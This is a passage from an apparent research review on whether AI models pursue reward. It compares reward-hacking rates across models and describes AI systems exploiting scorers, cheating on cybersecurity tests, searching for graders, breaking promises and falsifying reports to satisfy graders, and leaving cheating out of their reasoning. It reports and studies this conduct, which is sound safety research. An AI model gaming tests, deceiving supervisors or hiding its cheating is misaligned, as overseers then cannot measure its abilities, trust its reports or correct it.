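Selection may also act on AI systems after training, as people choose which ones to use, copy and develop further. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and armed forces already amounts to natural selection among AI systems, and will tend to favour selfish and deceptive ones. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accepts that AI systems vary, form lines of descent and succeed at different rates, but replies that people still decide which of them to develop. He compares them to dogs, which are mostly friendly because breeders did not let aggressive ones reproduce. Airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety. Boudry concedes that AI systems could become ruthless if people let them compete for survival without control.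 His argument is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfishness, but it is less reassuring about deception, because customers can choose only among AI systems that seem friendly and cannot see their goals.

### Whether more capable models exploit their scorers more

Much of the evidence about AI motives comes from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. A model can do this without wanting the score. Similarly, a student who copies his neighbour's answers may want a high mark, or he may copy out of habit. Mallen likewise does not count an agent as a fitness-seeker if it has merely learned one trick for getting past a faulty test.

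If greater capability made models pursue their scores, we might expect more capable models to hack more. At Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, checked for this in successful attempts at published tasks. They counted an attempt as a confirmed violation only if its record contained evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited a weakness to affect its score. On one set of programming tasks, they compared models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies. These are the percentages of passed tasks with at least one violation:

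| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The figures rise steeply and then fall. Part of the fall for Anthropic's models comes from the method, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the count. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 per cent, so the method explains little of the change. The models also ran with different software and access to outside information, and Luo and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive only.

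A model might stop reward hacking because training has given it better motives. But a model that wants reward would also stop if it learned that its developers now detect and penalise exploits, so a fall in hacking alone isn't enough to establish why a model stopped.

Other comparisons found less hacking in more capable models. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better coding agents do on tests they can see than on hidden tests of the same work. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though no model's gap was zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the more capable ones hacked less.

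The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether AI models attempted prohibited shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model did, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one test, which AISI had made impossible to solve by setting it up incorrectly, the model kept looking for a way round the problem until it triggered a security alert.

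A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but it may also have less need to because it can solve more problems honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers some support for this. Among the 13 models it studied, those that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

Thaman also compared DeepSeek's V3 with R1-Zero, which has the same basic design but was trained further by trial and error. V3 exploited its tasks 0.6 per cent of the time, and R1-Zero 13.9 per cent. This suggests that the further training, rather than general ability, caused the difference. However, the models' training also differed in other ways, and each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked ones.

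R1-Zero may simply have learned more shortcuts. In 72 per cent of the hacking cases Thaman found, the model explained its choice in its written reasoning, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate solution. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of research on AI testing, does not conclude from rates like these that larger or more capable models generally hack more.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). It notes, however, that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

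The cheating made it hard to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

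### Whether models want the score

A model's written reasoning can suggest why it does something. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a version of its o3 model during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers use "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model when nothing in the task mentions this. Such reasoning became more common as training went on, both in tests of ability and in tests of honesty and obedience. In the latter, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in a test of its behaviour rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

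In one task, the model mentioned oversight more and more often while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase was not just a result of writing more. It also searched more often for a grader in the files it could read. But successful reward hacking in training remained very rare during this period, so a model can think more about its score without exploiting the scoring more.

A critic in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects that any capable model will try to infer where its input comes from, and that this is not suspicious. This is a fair objection to treating every mention of a grader as evidence of a desire for reward. A student who wonders what an examiner is looking for may only want to understand the question. To find out what a model is aiming at, researchers need to change what it believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

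Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran an experiment to see whether a model follows graders or users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and the other copy read the opposite. Both styles work equally well, so if each copy uses the one it believes graders prefer, the model is following graders rather than users.

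Giving users the opposite preference is essential because in earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that others shared it. A model that wanted to help users might then have followed the grader's preference because it believed users shared it. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please users, graders or the company's leaders. It usually identified the right party, but less reliably for the model trained to please users.

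They then applied it to four versions of o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions had a stronger tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to anything they read about anyone's preferences.

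The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could not finish the work without it. One copy had learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Believes graders reward finishing | Believes graders reward honesty |
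|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, produced a similar pattern. This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to what a grader will reward. But it comes from a single training run of one family of models, before safety training, and the tasks were mostly short. Learning from the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways.

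Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tests they could exploit, and both had learned to do so. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2. The documents did not mention the exploits, so these models seem to have learned some general aim of satisfying graders as well as the specific exploits.

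Models may also represent graders internally without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of this inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of the training attempts it sampled. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that represented graders in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so those signals were affecting its behaviour.

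Asking a model about its behaviour is not reliable either. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised tests less often, or recognised them without writing so.

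Even a model that clearly follows the grader need not be a fitness-seeker. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer, which wants approval in order to avoid changes to its other goals. Some researchers doubt that current models could sustain such a plan. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argues that a model which reasoned a great deal about reward was probably not coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it could not yet manage long tasks. The author expects companies to train future models for longer tasks.
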